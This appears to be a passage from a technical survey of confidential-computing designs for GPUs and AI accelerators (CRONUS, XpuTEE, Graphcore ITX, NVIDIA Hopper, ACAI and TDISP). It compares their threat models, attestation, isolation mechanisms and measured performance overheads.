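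Two tenants on the same GPU still depend on the same micro OS and driver. The partition manager separates devices from one another, while the driver and the GPU's address spaces separate tenants within a device. A tenant who took over the GPU driver could presumably read another tenant's data on that GPU, but not data in partitions that share no memory with the driver's.

### Calls that do not wait for every step

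Splitting a program across partitions could make it very slow. In an ordinary remote procedure call, the CPU enclave sends a request and waits for the GPU enclave to reply. On Arm's partitioned secure world, this takes at least four context switches in each direction. Copying A and B to the GPU, multiplying them and copying C back would take four calls, or at least 32 switches.

CRONUS uses streaming calls instead. The CPU enclave first verifies the GPU enclave and sets up memory that only the two share. It then writes its requests into a ring buffer in that memory and continues working. A thread in the GPU enclave takes out the requests and completes them one at a time.

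One counter records how many requests the CPU enclave has sent, and another how many the GPU enclave has completed. The CPU enclave waits for the counters to match only when it needs a result or the program requires synchronisation. In the matrix program, it can send both inputs and the launch command without stopping, then wait for C.

The host can't read, reorder or replay these requests because it has no access to the shared memory. For the same reason, it can't observe the timing of individual calls, which Jiang and colleagues count as protection against the kind of leak that the Telekine paper demonstrated. The GPU's interrupts also go to its micro OS, so the host's driver no longer receives them.

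In CRONUS, the host creates the thread that processes the requests, and enclaves are scheduled outside the TEE. The host can still see roughly when a job starts and ends, and it can stop the thread from running. Jiang and colleagues exclude denial of service, timing attacks on the calls, and hardware side channels from their threat model.

### A GPU crash and recovery

Suppose the GPU's micro OS crashes while the CPU enclave is sending it matrix A. The CPU enclave doesn't know about the crash, which creates three dangers:

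- The host could start a malicious micro OS in the GPU's partition, and the CPU enclave might continue to write private data into memory that the newcomer can read.
- If the GPU enclave held a lock on the shared memory when it died, the CPU enclave could wait for it forever.
- The next program in the partition could find parts of A in the GPU's memory or in the shared buffer.

Restarting the whole server would remove all three, but it would also end every other tenant's work. CRONUS restarts only the failed partition, after the partition manager learns of the failure in one of three ways. The micro OS can report that it has crashed, the manager can notice that it has stopped responding, or the host or the partition can request a restart, for example to install an update. The recovery then works as follows:

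1. The partition manager finds every partition that shares memory with the failed one. It removes the shared pages from the CPU's stage-2 page tables and from the tables that control device access. It also refuses new requests to share memory with the failed partition.
2. A clean-up function erases the GPU's state and the shared memory.
3. Only then does CRONUS load a new micro OS and mark the partition as ready.
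4. When the CPU enclave next tries to use the shared memory, the access causes a fault. The partition manager gives the CPU's partition back the pages it owns, and the enclave receives a signal that the GPU enclave has failed.

The first step protects matrix A from a malicious replacement, because the CPU enclave can no longer write to the old buffer. The fault in the last step also prevents the endless wait for a lock. CRONUS allows a page to be shared only once, because otherwise a third enclave might wait for the same lock without ever touching a page that causes a fault.

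The clean-up keeps A from the partition's next user only if it removes everything from the GPU. HETEE's designers had found it difficult to clear a GPU completely without cutting its power, and the CRONUS paper doesn't explain how its clean-up function clears a real card.

Recovery is also less thorough when a single enclave crashes and its micro OS keeps running. The micro OS removes the enclave's page mappings, but the paper doesn't mention erasing its GPU memory. If that memory isn't erased, the GPU driver would determine whether the next tenant could find leftover data, as it did in the tests by Di Pietro and colleagues.

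To test recovery, the researchers ran two matrix tasks in separate partitions and deliberately crashed one. The partition recovered in hundreds of milliseconds, while restarting the whole system took about two minutes. But the test ran in Arm's simulator, which can't connect to a real GPU, so a waiting loop replaced the GPU's work and the result excludes the time needed to clear a real card. HETEE's partial software wipe would take about 0.2 seconds, so recovery on real hardware would probably still be much faster than a restart.

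Recovery protects the data, but all tenants on the crashed GPU lose their work, and the user has to submit the failed task again. A hostile host could keep a tenant from ever finishing by repeatedly requesting restarts. CRONUS thus improves availability after an accidental fault in another device, but not against the machine's owner. Most of the other prototypes don't guarantee availability either, although AvaGPU is designed to guarantee time for urgent tasks.

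### Taking turns or running side by side

Tenants can share a GPU in two ways. In time sharing, they take turns using the whole GPU. In spatial sharing, they run work at the same time on different parts of the chip.

The main danger of time sharing is leftover data, which takes time to clear. In their comparison table, Jiang and colleagues say that HETEE needs a cold reboot of the accelerator whenever the tenant changes, although HETEE's designers had proposed a faster software wipe.

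With spatial sharing, tenants also compete for caches, memory bandwidth and processing units, which is why Telekine's designers recommended one tenant at a time. Wang and Oswald note that a GPU's many parallel threads let attackers exploit contention for these resources at a fine scale. Two cooperating programs can also use this contention as a covert channel, with one causing delays that the other reads as a message.

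NVIDIA's technologies for sharing a GPU provide different levels of isolation. Its Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several CUDA programs at once, but Wang and Oswald consider it unsuitable for tenants who distrust one another because it lacks the address-space isolation of true virtualisation. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs have separate address spaces. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100, also gives each tenant its own compute cores, memory and cache.

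The CRONUS paper names MPS as one way to share an accelerator securely, which conflicts with Wang and Oswald's assessment. Its prototype instead kept tenants in separate GPU address spaces, so they could not directly read one another's memory. They still shared caches and memory bandwidth because the cards didn't support MIG.

To measure the benefit of spatial sharing, the researchers trained up to eight copies of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on one GPU. Running the copies side by side raised throughput by up to 63.4% compared with running them in turn. The conference slides report up to 43% less total computing time, which would mean about 75% more throughput, so the two figures don't quite match. LeNet leaves much of a GPU idle, so a larger network would probably gain less.

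With four copies, competition for the GPU's resources began to slow the training, so the tenants could affect one another's speed, which is what a contention attack needs. The researchers did not test whether such an attack would reveal anything useful.

### What the CRONUS prototype measured

No commercial processor supported the partitioned secure world when Jiang and colleagues built CRONUS. They ran most performance tests in QEMU, emulating a four-core Arm machine on an Intel server with four real NVIDIA GPUs (listed as 2080s in the paper's main text and 2080 Tis in the slides). QEMU did not support the partitioned secure world either, so the prototype separated the micro OSes with ordinary address spaces.

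They compared CRONUS with unprotected software, with a single TrustZone operating system that held all the drivers, and with their own version of HIX on TrustZone. The main results were:

| Test | Device | CRONUS overhead |
|---|---|---:|
| Rodinia programs | GPU | under 7.1% |
| Training LeNet, ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet | GPU | under 0.8% |
| Neural-network operations | Simulated NPU | under 2% |

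HIX on TrustZone added about 5.3% to training time. It encrypted its messages and sent one for every control request to the driver, while CRONUS sent one for each CUDA function. When the researchers replaced CRONUS's streaming calls with ordinary ones, it became much slower on the Rodinia programs but was still faster than HIX.

Part of this advantage comes from weaker protection. Like GEVisor, CRONUS sends data to the GPU unencrypted and leaves physical attacks out of its threat model. Its designers suggest adding memory and bus encryption later.

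The percentages may also differ on real hardware, because the emulator slowed the CPU's work but not the GPU's. The simulated NPU even ran neural networks faster than the CPU, because its simulator ran directly on the Intel processor while the Arm code ran in the emulator.

CRONUS also supports direct PCIe transfers between GPUs, which HIX does not. In tests with up to four GPUs, training was fastest when they exchanged data this way instead of through the host's memory.

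Jiang and colleagues had to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's CUDA library before their open-source driver and runtime could use the 2080 cards. Supporting a new accelerator therefore took more work than might be suggested by their claim that CRONUS can run existing PCIe drivers with almost no changes.

### XpuTEE on Intel servers

XpuTEE, published in *ACM Transactions on Computer Systems* in 2025, also protects work on existing GPUs without changing them. Wang, Huang and colleagues group it with CRONUS and Honeycomb as designs that combine an older accelerator with a particular CPU TEE. XpuTEE uses Intel's SGX or TDX and modifies software in VMX root mode, the privilege level at which hypervisors run on Intel processors.

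XpuTEE is closer to GEVisor than to CRONUS in which components it trusts. CRONUS gives each device a separate partition and supports several types of accelerator, while the survey lists XpuTEE as GPU-only. XpuTEE's advantage is that cloud providers already have many Intel servers. Jiang and colleagues had expected that moving CRONUS to SGX would require new hardware, and that TDX would first need a secure path to devices.

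The survey lists a hardware root of trust in CRONUS's accelerators but no attestation module on XpuTEE's GPUs. XpuTEE can therefore use older cards that have no factory key, but a remote user can't authenticate such a card directly and would have to rely on the CPU's attestation and on the modified software beneath the cloud's virtual machines.

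## Graphcore ITX and NVIDIA Hopper: enclaves in silicon

Graphcore and NVIDIA have both built AI accelerators that contain a secret identity key, which XpuTEE's older cards lack, and circuits that encrypt data entering or leaving the device.

Graphcore worked with Microsoft on IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), an experimental addition to its Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The team included Vaswani and Volos, two of the three researchers behind Graviton. It released a preprint, *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022), and the published version appeared as *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023). NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode in the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. It was the first GPU confidential mode that customers could buy.

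### Why an IPU can do without a CPU enclave

An IPU has 1,472 small cores called tiles, each with its own memory on the chip, about 900 MB in total. In each round of work, the tiles wait for one another, exchange data, and then compute. The compiler schedules each tile's work in advance, including every transfer to and from the host.

On a GPU, the host runtime selects each kernel launch while the program runs, so Graviton had to protect the runtime in an enclave. A compiled IPU program contains its whole sequence of operations. Once the program is on the chip, the host only has to supply data, which the owner can encrypt before the job starts.

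Suppose one company owns matrix A and another owns matrix B, and neither trusts the other or the cloud provider. With ITX, they can multiply the matrices as follows:

1. B's owner compiles the program on a trusted machine and encrypts it along with B. The compiler also produces a manifest with the program's hash and the data it will use. A's owner encrypts A with a separate key. Both upload their files to the server.
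2. The host asks for a protected job. A security chip, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), switches the IPU into trusted mode, which shuts the host out of its configuration registers and memory. The CCU then clears the tiles' memory.
3. The CCU signs an attestation report that covers the IPU's settings, the manifest and the identities of both owners. Each owner checks the report and sends the CCU a decryption key that the host can't read.
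4. The CCU loads the keys into the IPU's encryption engines. The tiles fetch the program, then A and B, and send back C in encrypted form. Only the recipients that both owners approved get the key to C.

The owners can disconnect after the third step, whereas Telekine's client had to stay connected throughout the job. The owners must still trust the compiler to translate the program correctly, but each can compile the source code independently and check that the results match.

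This arrangement suits training, where the parties are known in advance, and also works for inference with a few regular customers. For a large and changing group of customers, Vaswani and colleagues suggest adding a small trusted program that receives requests and re-encrypts them for the IPU. The program would run in a CPU enclave, though not necessarily on the same machine.

### Encryption at the edge of the IPU

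Four encryption engines sit between the IPU's PCIe controller and its tiles, two for each direction. Each handles 16 GB per second, so together they can keep up with the PCIe link. The tiles' memory needs no encryption because the data never leaves the chip. In total, the additions to the chip take up less than 1% of its area.

Data crosses the link in frames of up to 1,024 bytes. Each frame starts with a 16-byte number that identifies the data stream and the frame's position in it, and ends with a 16-byte authentication tag. Together, the number and tag take up about 3% of a full frame. An engine can verify that a frame is genuine but not that it is the expected one, so software on the tile checks the number. This detects frames that the host has replayed or reordered.

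Graviton prevented replay by keeping a running count of messages on each side. ITX's numbered frames let many tiles fetch different parts of the data at once without coordinating their order.

ITX also hides some of the timing that Telekine was designed to conceal. Only one job runs on the IPU at a time, memory accesses take a fixed time, and the host doesn't launch a neural network's layers separately. Vaswani and colleagues conclude that the host can time a whole batch but not each layer. They did not test this with an attack, and they leave timing and power measurements mostly out of scope.

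### The overhead of ITX

The researchers trained three image-recognition networks of different depths on Cifar-10, using one IPU. The paper reports throughput for all three and running times for the largest. The other running times below follow from the number of images processed:

| Network | Unprotected (s) | ITX (s) | Added time (s) | Overhead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-20 | 58 | 92 | 34 | 58% |
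| ResNet-56 | 181 | 207 | 26 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 1,089 | 1,123 | 34 | 3% |

ITX adds about half a minute to a training job, regardless of the network's size. Nearly all of this time is spent creating, attesting, starting and ending the protected job, and encryption during training accounts for only 4% of the overhead. The paper's reported overhead of less than 5% is therefore a fair estimate for training that lasts hours or days, but not for short jobs.

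The paper also reports that ITX was 13 to 17 times as fast as a confidential virtual machine on a 48-core AMD server. The IPU was already 12 to 20 times as fast without protection, so the speedup comes mostly from using an accelerator instead of a CPU.

### How close ITX came to a product

ITX got further than Graviton because Graphcore built its encryption engines into an actual chip, the GC200, and sent the design for manufacture in 2020. But the tests ran the chip at reduced speed on an early development board that was not for sale.

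The root of trust, the CCU, is a separate microcontroller on the circuit board, not part of the IPU chip. It generates its own secret the first time it starts, so not even the manufacturer knows it. The keys travel to the IPU over wires on the board, where someone with a probe could steal them. The links between IPUs are also unencrypted. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the CCU onto the chip and encrypting the links in a later generation.

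The software was also incomplete. It supported only one IPU, could not resume an interrupted job, and did not check that the decrypted program matches the hash in the manifest. Without that check, B's owner in the matrix example could presumably run a program that A's owner had not approved, perhaps one that copies A into the result.

In 2023, the researchers still called ITX experimental and said turning it into a production system would take significant work. They wrote that NVIDIA's design "shares the same core principles", since it has a hardware root of trust, encrypted transfers and trusted memory inside the package, but they did not claim that ITX influenced NVIDIA's design.

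### Hopper's confidential mode

Unlike Graphcore ITX, NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The application, CUDA and the full GPU driver all run inside this virtual machine, which has the whole GPU to itself. Existing applications run without changes.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the mode works, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University studied it on an H100 in an AMD server. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted calls to the encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They described their findings in a preprint, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), and then in a conference paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

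The mode is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the host, records or alters PCIe traffic, replaces the GPU's firmware, or moves the GPU to another virtual machine. Like Graviton, it trusts the memory inside the GPU package and does not encrypt it.

### Four kinds of processor and 44 keys

The H100's security functions are spread over several small processors inside the GPU:

| Processor | Main tasks | Session keys |
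|---|---|---:|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks the signature on the GSP's firmware before starting it | 0 |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises the GPU, manages its resources and agrees on a master secret with the driver | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, checks signed commands and erases memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Move data across the boundary, encrypting or decrypting it | 32 |

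When the virtual machine starts, its driver passes firmware to the FSP, which accepts it only if NVIDIA has signed it. The FSP starts the GSP, and the GSP starts SEC2.

The driver and the GSP then set up an encrypted session using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices. From the resulting master secret, they derive 44 keys. Each copy engine has four, because it uses different keys for each direction and for applications and drivers:

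8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels = 32 keys

SEC2 has keys only for incoming messages because it can decrypt and verify data but not encrypt it. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it this way.

As in Graviton's design, a key installed at the factory certifies a second key, which signs the attestation report. NVIDIA's report contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings. A program in the virtual machine compares them with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with NVIDIA whether any certificates have been revoked. If both checks pass, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

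The researchers found conflicting descriptions of which processor produces this report. It is SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents, but the FSP according to a 2023 conference talk about the mode. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the user.

### What the host can still reach

Most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region, which the host can't access over PCIe. The 2025 preprint by Gu and colleagues gives 90% as an example. A firewall in the GPU also hides most of the control registers. To test the firewall, the researchers read all 16 MB of the GPU's register space, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and on:

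| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---:|---:|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In their conference talk, Gu and colleagues summarised this as hiding 99.78% of control registers. But that figure is the share of reads that returned zero, and most of those addresses had returned only errors with the mode off. The number of readable values is a better measure. It fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is still a 99.7% reduction.

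NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining 1,042 values are for, and the researchers asked it to do so. Their program only read the registers, so the test doesn't show which ones the host could still write to.

### The matrix multiplication on an H100

If the matrix program from the first section runs in a confidential virtual machine with an H100, parts of the process resemble Graviton and others resemble HIX. Gu and colleagues describe both as earlier research but do not say that NVIDIA drew on either.

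As in HIX, the H100's driver is trusted. But HIX had one driver that held every user's keys, while each H100 customer has a separate copy of the driver in their own virtual machine, so a driver flaw should expose only that customer's data. The customer has to trust much more code than with Graviton, including the driver and the guest operating system. The H100's factory key and signed report are closer to Graviton, since HIX had no way to check who made the GPU.

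**Allocating memory.** The driver chooses the pages for A, B and C and asks the GPU to update its page tables. Graviton checked each request against its ownership table because the driver was untrusted. The published analyses of Hopper describe no such table, and HIX had none. Hopper's firewall resembles Graviton's protected region in that both stop the host from reaching the matrices over MMIO.

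**Copying A and B.** The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the CPU encrypts the matrices with AES-GCM and puts them in a bounce buffer in shared memory. A copy engine fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into protected memory. Graviton and HIX also used encrypted bounce buffers but decrypted the data with ordinary GPU kernels. Hopper's use of copy hardware for decryption is closer to ITX.

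The host can still redirect this traffic, which HIX prevented by locking the PCIe routes. On Hopper, however, the host would get only encrypted data, and an imitation GPU would fail attestation.

**Sending the launch command.** Graviton had already encrypted commands, but doing so is harder on Hopper because the command queue has to be in protected memory, where the CPU can't write. Gu and colleagues traced how the part of the driver that manages unified memory solves this. The driver first sends SEC2 a set of signed commands, and SEC2 verifies them and sets up the queues in protected memory.

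Each of these queues then repeats two steps. The first, which never changes, decrypts the driver's next instructions into protected memory. The second carries out those instructions, which decrypt the real commands and start them on a copy engine. Each queue has a partner that then returns it to its starting point. There are 16 pairs, so the driver can have 16 batches of commands in progress.

The CUDA component that launches the multiplication is closed source. The researchers saw it fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and think it protects launches in a similar way, but they could not confirm this. They also found that some details of the communication, such as queue positions and timing, remain visible to the host.

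The matrices are unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the kernel multiplies them, as in both prototypes. On Hopper, unlike Graviton, a compute engine that has used protected memory can't then access unprotected memory, so a faulty kernel can't write matrix A where the host could read it.

To return C, a copy engine encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer, and the CPU decrypts it inside the virtual machine. When the program frees its memory, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite the pages. If the host takes the GPU away during the job, SEC2 deletes the keys and wipes the memory before anything outside can read it. Graviton recovered from a forced shutdown in much the same way, but HIX needed a power cycle.

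Graviton's designers had left work across several GPUs for later, and the problem was only partly solved. The test system did not support multi-GPU work in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues also report, citing an NVIDIA presentation, that Hopper does not encrypt data on the NVLink connections between GPUs.

### Copying slows down and computing does not

Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, measured an H100 in an Intel server. They ran standard benchmark programs in a TDX virtual machine with the confidential mode on, and in an ordinary virtual machine with it off. The mode had these average effects:

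| Operation | Time relative to an ordinary virtual machine |
|---|---:|
| Copying data | 5.80 times |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 times |
| Freeing GPU memory | 10.54 times |
| Launching a kernel | 1.42 times |
| Waiting in the queue before a kernel starts | 2.32 times |
| Running a kernel | 1.005 times |

Kernels ran at almost full speed because the GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory. The last figure excludes programs that use unified memory.

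The CPU limited copies to at most 3.03 GB per second. A single core does the encryption, and in a separate test one core could encrypt 3.36 GB per second. Copying the encrypted data into the bounce buffer may explain the difference. ITX avoids this bottleneck when the owners encrypt their data in advance, because the server's CPU then only has to pass it on.

This is still more than seven times the rate of Graviton's emulation, and an H100 could move all the data in HIX's largest matrix test in about half a second. But an H100 multiplies matrices far faster than HIX's GTX 580, so copying could still take a large share of the total time.

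Launches are slower because the driver has to communicate with the GPU through the untrusted host. Each time, the CPU leaves the protected virtual machine, passes through Intel's TDX software and later returns. The driver may also have to set up a new bounce buffer. An image-processing program with only ten launches had the largest slowdown, with launching taking 5.31 times as long.

This delay most affects programs that launch many short kernels. When a kernel runs for a long time, the CPU can prepare the next launch while the current one runs, which hides the delay. Yang and colleagues found that merging short kernels into longer ones helped up to a point, but a single very large kernel was slow to launch.

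Unified memory had by far the highest overhead. It provides the on-demand loading that Graviton and HIX lacked, but Hopper must encrypt every page that moves between the CPU and the GPU. In confidential mode, kernels that used unified memory took 189 times as long on average as kernels with ordinary copies and no protection, compared with 5.3 times as long when the mode was off.

Training image-recognition networks fell between these extremes. Six networks took 31% longer to train on average with batches of 64 images, but only 6.7% longer with batches of 1,024. Both cases use the same amount of image data, so most of the difference probably comes from the number of separate transfers and launches.

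### Why language models often lose less

A language model's weights are large, but a server usually has to copy them to the GPU only once. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each:

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB

16 GB ÷ 3.03 GB per second ≈ 5.3 seconds

After that, the weights stay in GPU memory. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) is only about 4 KB if each token is a 4-byte number, and the answer is similarly small. The GPU reads billions of weights from its own memory to produce each new token, and confidential mode doesn't slow those reads.

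With vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the confidential mode reduced throughput by at most about 13%, judging from the rounded speedups in the paper. Throughput fell by 10% to 12% with a single request. With 128 requests at a time, the loss ranged from about 13% for the shortest sequences to nothing measurable for the two longest. With 8 requests, the confidential mode was slightly faster, which Yang and colleagues don't explain.

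A version of the model compressed to 4-bit weights lost up to 14% of its throughput. It generated tokens faster when handling a few requests at a time, so the fixed time for launches and small transfers made up a larger share of the total.

Language models lose this advantage when a server moves a lot of data during inference. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for the tokens a model has already processed. If GPU memory fills up, the server can move part of the cache to host memory and copy it back later.

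Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured how confidential computing affects performance on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs with TDX. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but language-model serving lost 13% to 27% of its throughput, and restoring a cache could take more than twice as long. Yin and Wang found that the main cause was the path between the virtual machine and the GPU, where each protected copy is slow to set up and copies that would normally overlap run one at a time.

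NVIDIA reports that confidential inference on Blackwell reaches up to 98% of normal performance. This is a best case, so it doesn't contradict Yin and Wang's results, which come from a company that sells confidential computing services. The difference shows how much the overhead depends on what crosses the PCIe bus. Blackwell is designed to let the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly, which would remove the bounce buffer and its software encryption.

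## ACAI and TDISP: devices inside confidential virtual machines

Hopper relies on a bounce buffer because devices cannot access a confidential virtual machine's private memory. On AMD servers, for example, the processor keeps a table of who owns each page, and the IOMMU checks this table before a device can read or write memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains that without this check, the hypervisor could program a device to fetch a virtual machine's private pages.

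Gu and colleagues point out that this restriction matters less for network cards and disks because software commonly encrypts their data anyway. With a GPU, both ends of each transfer need to encrypt and decrypt. Sridhara and colleagues count three copies and four encryption or decryption steps, two in software and two in hardware, for each transfer through a bounce buffer. Direct access to private memory would require only one copy and the two hardware steps.

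In 2024, Sridhara and colleagues presented ACAI, which provides this access on Arm's CCA. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has standardised a similar approach as the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP).

### Attacks that direct access makes possible

RME Device Attach, an extension to CCA, lets devices access the memory of realms, which are CCA's confidential virtual machines. But Sridhara and colleagues found no explanation in the specification of how to tie a device to a particular realm. Suppose realm 1 holds matrix A and owns a GPU, and an attacker controls the hypervisor and has a second device in the same server.

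The second device could pose as the GPU. Each PCIe packet contains a requester ID that identifies its sender, but a device can put any number there.

The hypervisor programs the SMMU, so it could also add A's pages to the second device's translation table. Some devices can bypass the SMMU's translation by using Address Translation Services, a performance feature that lets them use physical addresses directly.

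An attacker could instead attach the second device to a malicious realm, realm 2. CCA's granule protection table gives the pages of both realms the same label, so it would not stop realm 2's device from reading realm 1's matrix.

Finally, the attacker could present an emulated GPU, or replace the real one after the user has checked it. PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) feature protects packets in hardware. But Sridhara and colleagues note that IDE alone does not protect against a hostile hypervisor, which can access the keys.

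### How ACAI ties a device to one realm

ACAI is based on five rules:

- Each attached accelerator has a unique identity that nobody can forge.
- Only one realm can own and configure an accelerator.
- The realm and its accelerator use the same translation from the realm's addresses to physical memory.
- No two realm addresses lead to the same physical page.
- No two accelerators can reach the same page of protected memory.

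Two trusted programs enforce these rules: the secure monitor, which StrongBox and CAGE also relied on, and the realm management monitor, a small hypervisor that isolates realms from each other.

When the host creates realm 1, it must move the GPU's registers and configuration space into realm memory, where the host can no longer change them. The realm management monitor checks that the host has moved them. The secure monitor then confirms that no other realm owns the GPU, resets it, and loads a unique link key into the GPU and the PCIe root port. It reads the GPU's configuration and attestation report only after loading the key, because a device that someone swaps in later will not have the key.

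The realm's own attestation report includes the GPU's report, so a remote user can check both before sending A. The realm then asks the realm management monitor to share A's pages with the GPU, which fetches them as follows:

1. The GPU sends an encrypted read request with a marker called the T bit, which identifies it as a request for protected memory.
2. The root port looks up the key for the GPU's requester ID and decrypts the request. If another device has forged the ID, decryption fails and the root port discards the packet.
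3. The SMMU looks up the address in the GPU's own translation table. Realm 2's device has a different table, which does not contain A's pages.
4. The granule check confirms that the request may access realm memory.
5. The CPU's memory controller decrypts A as it leaves main memory, and the root port encrypts it again for the PCIe link.

ACAI keeps the SMMU's tables in memory that only the monitor can change, so the hypervisor has to request each update from the monitor. The monitor accepts only settings on a list of safe ones, and Address Translation Services are not on it.

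ACAI needs no changes to CCA hardware, but it requires an accelerator with its own TEE. It ties the accelerator to one realm until that realm shuts down, and leaves sharing between realms to future work.

ACAI accepts a large trusted computing base (TCB) so that applications and drivers can run without changes. The monitor, the realm management monitor and the guest's Linux kernel have about 25.9 million lines of code, and the GPU's driver and runtime add another 203,000. ACAI itself adds only 3,704. CAGE, by contrast, kept the GPU driver outside the TCB.

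### What the ACAI prototype measured

Like CAGE's designers, Sridhara and colleagues had no processor with CCA, so they ran ACAI in Arm's simulator on an Intel workstation. They connected the simulator's memory to a Xilinx FPGA and a real GeForce GTX 460 SE, an old GPU that worked with the open-source software HIX had used. The connection bypassed the simulated SMMU, so they recorded PCIe traffic separately and replayed it through the SMMU to account for the SMMU's processing. The prototype did not model device attestation, link keys or memory encryption.

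The simulator counts CPU instructions and cannot measure time. Compared with unprotected programs, ACAI increased the instruction count by an average of 43.5% for nine Rodinia programs on the GPU and 12.1% for four programs on the FPGA. These figures include the overhead of CCA itself. The FPGA programs transferred at most 128 KB each, so they are a weak test of a system for moving large amounts of data.

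The GPU average also appears to leave out initialisation. The paper breaks each program's instruction count into stages. Averaging only the stages that run kernels and copy data gives about 43%, and including setup raises the average to about 88%. Setup made up 72% of the instructions for K-nearest Neighbors, the program that moved the least data, but would matter much less for a long job.

An equivalent design with bounce buffers needed 26.8 times as many instructions as ACAI on the GPU. This comparison favours ACAI because the simulated CPU encrypted data without special AES instructions, so Sridhara and colleagues estimated the overhead on an Arm board that had them. Bounce-buffer transfers still took 16 to 19 times as long as ACAI's requests to trusted software. Sridhara and colleagues describe the difference as about two orders of magnitude, but their figures are closer to one.

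Giving the GPU access to all of the realm's memory from the start can reduce these requests. This made ACAI about 26% faster on the GPU, but a compromised GPU could then read everything in the realm. With a bounce buffer, a device can reach only the data that the virtual machine has placed there. Direct access therefore makes the device's attestation more important.

### How TDISP admits a device

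ACAI had to define its own way to admit a device. TDISP gives CPU and device makers a common procedure, with a security manager on each side. The manager on the CPU side is software or firmware that the virtual machine already has to trust, such as Intel's TDX module. If the matrix program runs in a confidential virtual machine, TDISP connects a GPU to it in five stages:

1. The CPU's manager authenticates the GPU and collects signed measurements of its firmware over SPDM, the protocol that Hopper also uses.
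2. The manager sets up IDE keys in the GPU and the root port. The hardware at each end then encrypts the data in each packet and detects changes, so the CPU does not need to encrypt matrix A in software.
3. The hypervisor has already assigned the GPU's addresses and other settings. The manager asks the GPU to lock them. The GPU returns a one-time number and a report of the locked configuration.
4. The virtual machine checks the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration. If it accepts them, the manager sends the one-time number back with a start command, so the acceptance applies only to this lock. The IOMMU then lets the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory.
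5. If someone changes a locked setting or the link's encryption fails, the GPU enters an error state. It stops accessing private memory and must not expose the data it holds. To use the GPU again, the host has to unlock it, which clears that data, and then repeat the lock and the acceptance.

While the GPU is running, the T bit marks protected requests in both directions. The GPU sets it when reading matrix A, and the root port sets it when the virtual machine writes to the GPU's protected registers. The GPU rejects the hypervisor's writes to those registers because they lack the T bit.

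### The lock compared with HIX's

HIX also locked a device's configuration, but its lock was in the CPU:

| | HIX | ACAI | TDISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the lock | PCIe root complex | Trusted software and CCA's memory checks | The device |
| What happens when host software tries to change the configuration | The root complex discards the change | The CPU blocks access to the configuration space | The device stops protected work |
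| Protection against someone tapping or altering the PCIe link | Encryption of bulk data only | Link encryption | Link encryption |

HIX's lock protects only against the operating system, while TDISP is designed for systems where the hypervisor, other devices and the link may all be hostile. TDISP also does not need to lock the path to the GPU, as HIX did, because a device that receives a redirected packet cannot decrypt it.

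A hostile hypervisor can end a job with a single write, because TDISP does not prevent it from trying to change a setting. All of these designs exclude such denial of service from their threat models. HIX's lock was stronger in this narrow respect, although the operating system could still end every job by killing the GPU enclave.

### What servers supported by late 2026

TDISP was a published standard by 2026, but customers could not count on a server supporting it. *CVM-Store* (October 2026), a paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, describes it as "not yet widely commercially available". TDISP needs support from the CPU, the device and the operating system. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must be able to pass encrypted packets through.

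Intel's version is called TDX Connect. Its February 2023 guide for device makers did not guarantee that the interfaces would appear in any product (Intel, 2023). Intel later said that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect, but that operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later in 2025. The February 2026 version of the specification for communication between the virtual machine and the hypervisor was still marked as a draft (Intel, 2026).

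Intel's processors therefore had the feature before the rest of the system was ready. When Intel (2026) announced Xeon 6 as the host CPU for NVIDIA's DGX Rubin NVL8 systems, it listed "Encrypted Bounce Buffer" as the protection for data between CPU and GPU. This suggests that even systems with Blackwell's successor would start out with the older method.

AMD's version is SEV-TIO, which Honeycomb's designers said they had used. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, current processors can let an attested device access private memory directly if the platform, the device and the guest operating system all support it. Other systems still use bounce buffers. The virtual machine's attestation report shows whether the feature is present, so a remote user does not have to rely on the cloud provider's claim.

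Operating system support also came late. Gu and colleagues date the first Linux support to version 6.19, released in February 2026. Their H100 test system did not have Trusted I/O, NVIDIA's name for direct access to private memory.

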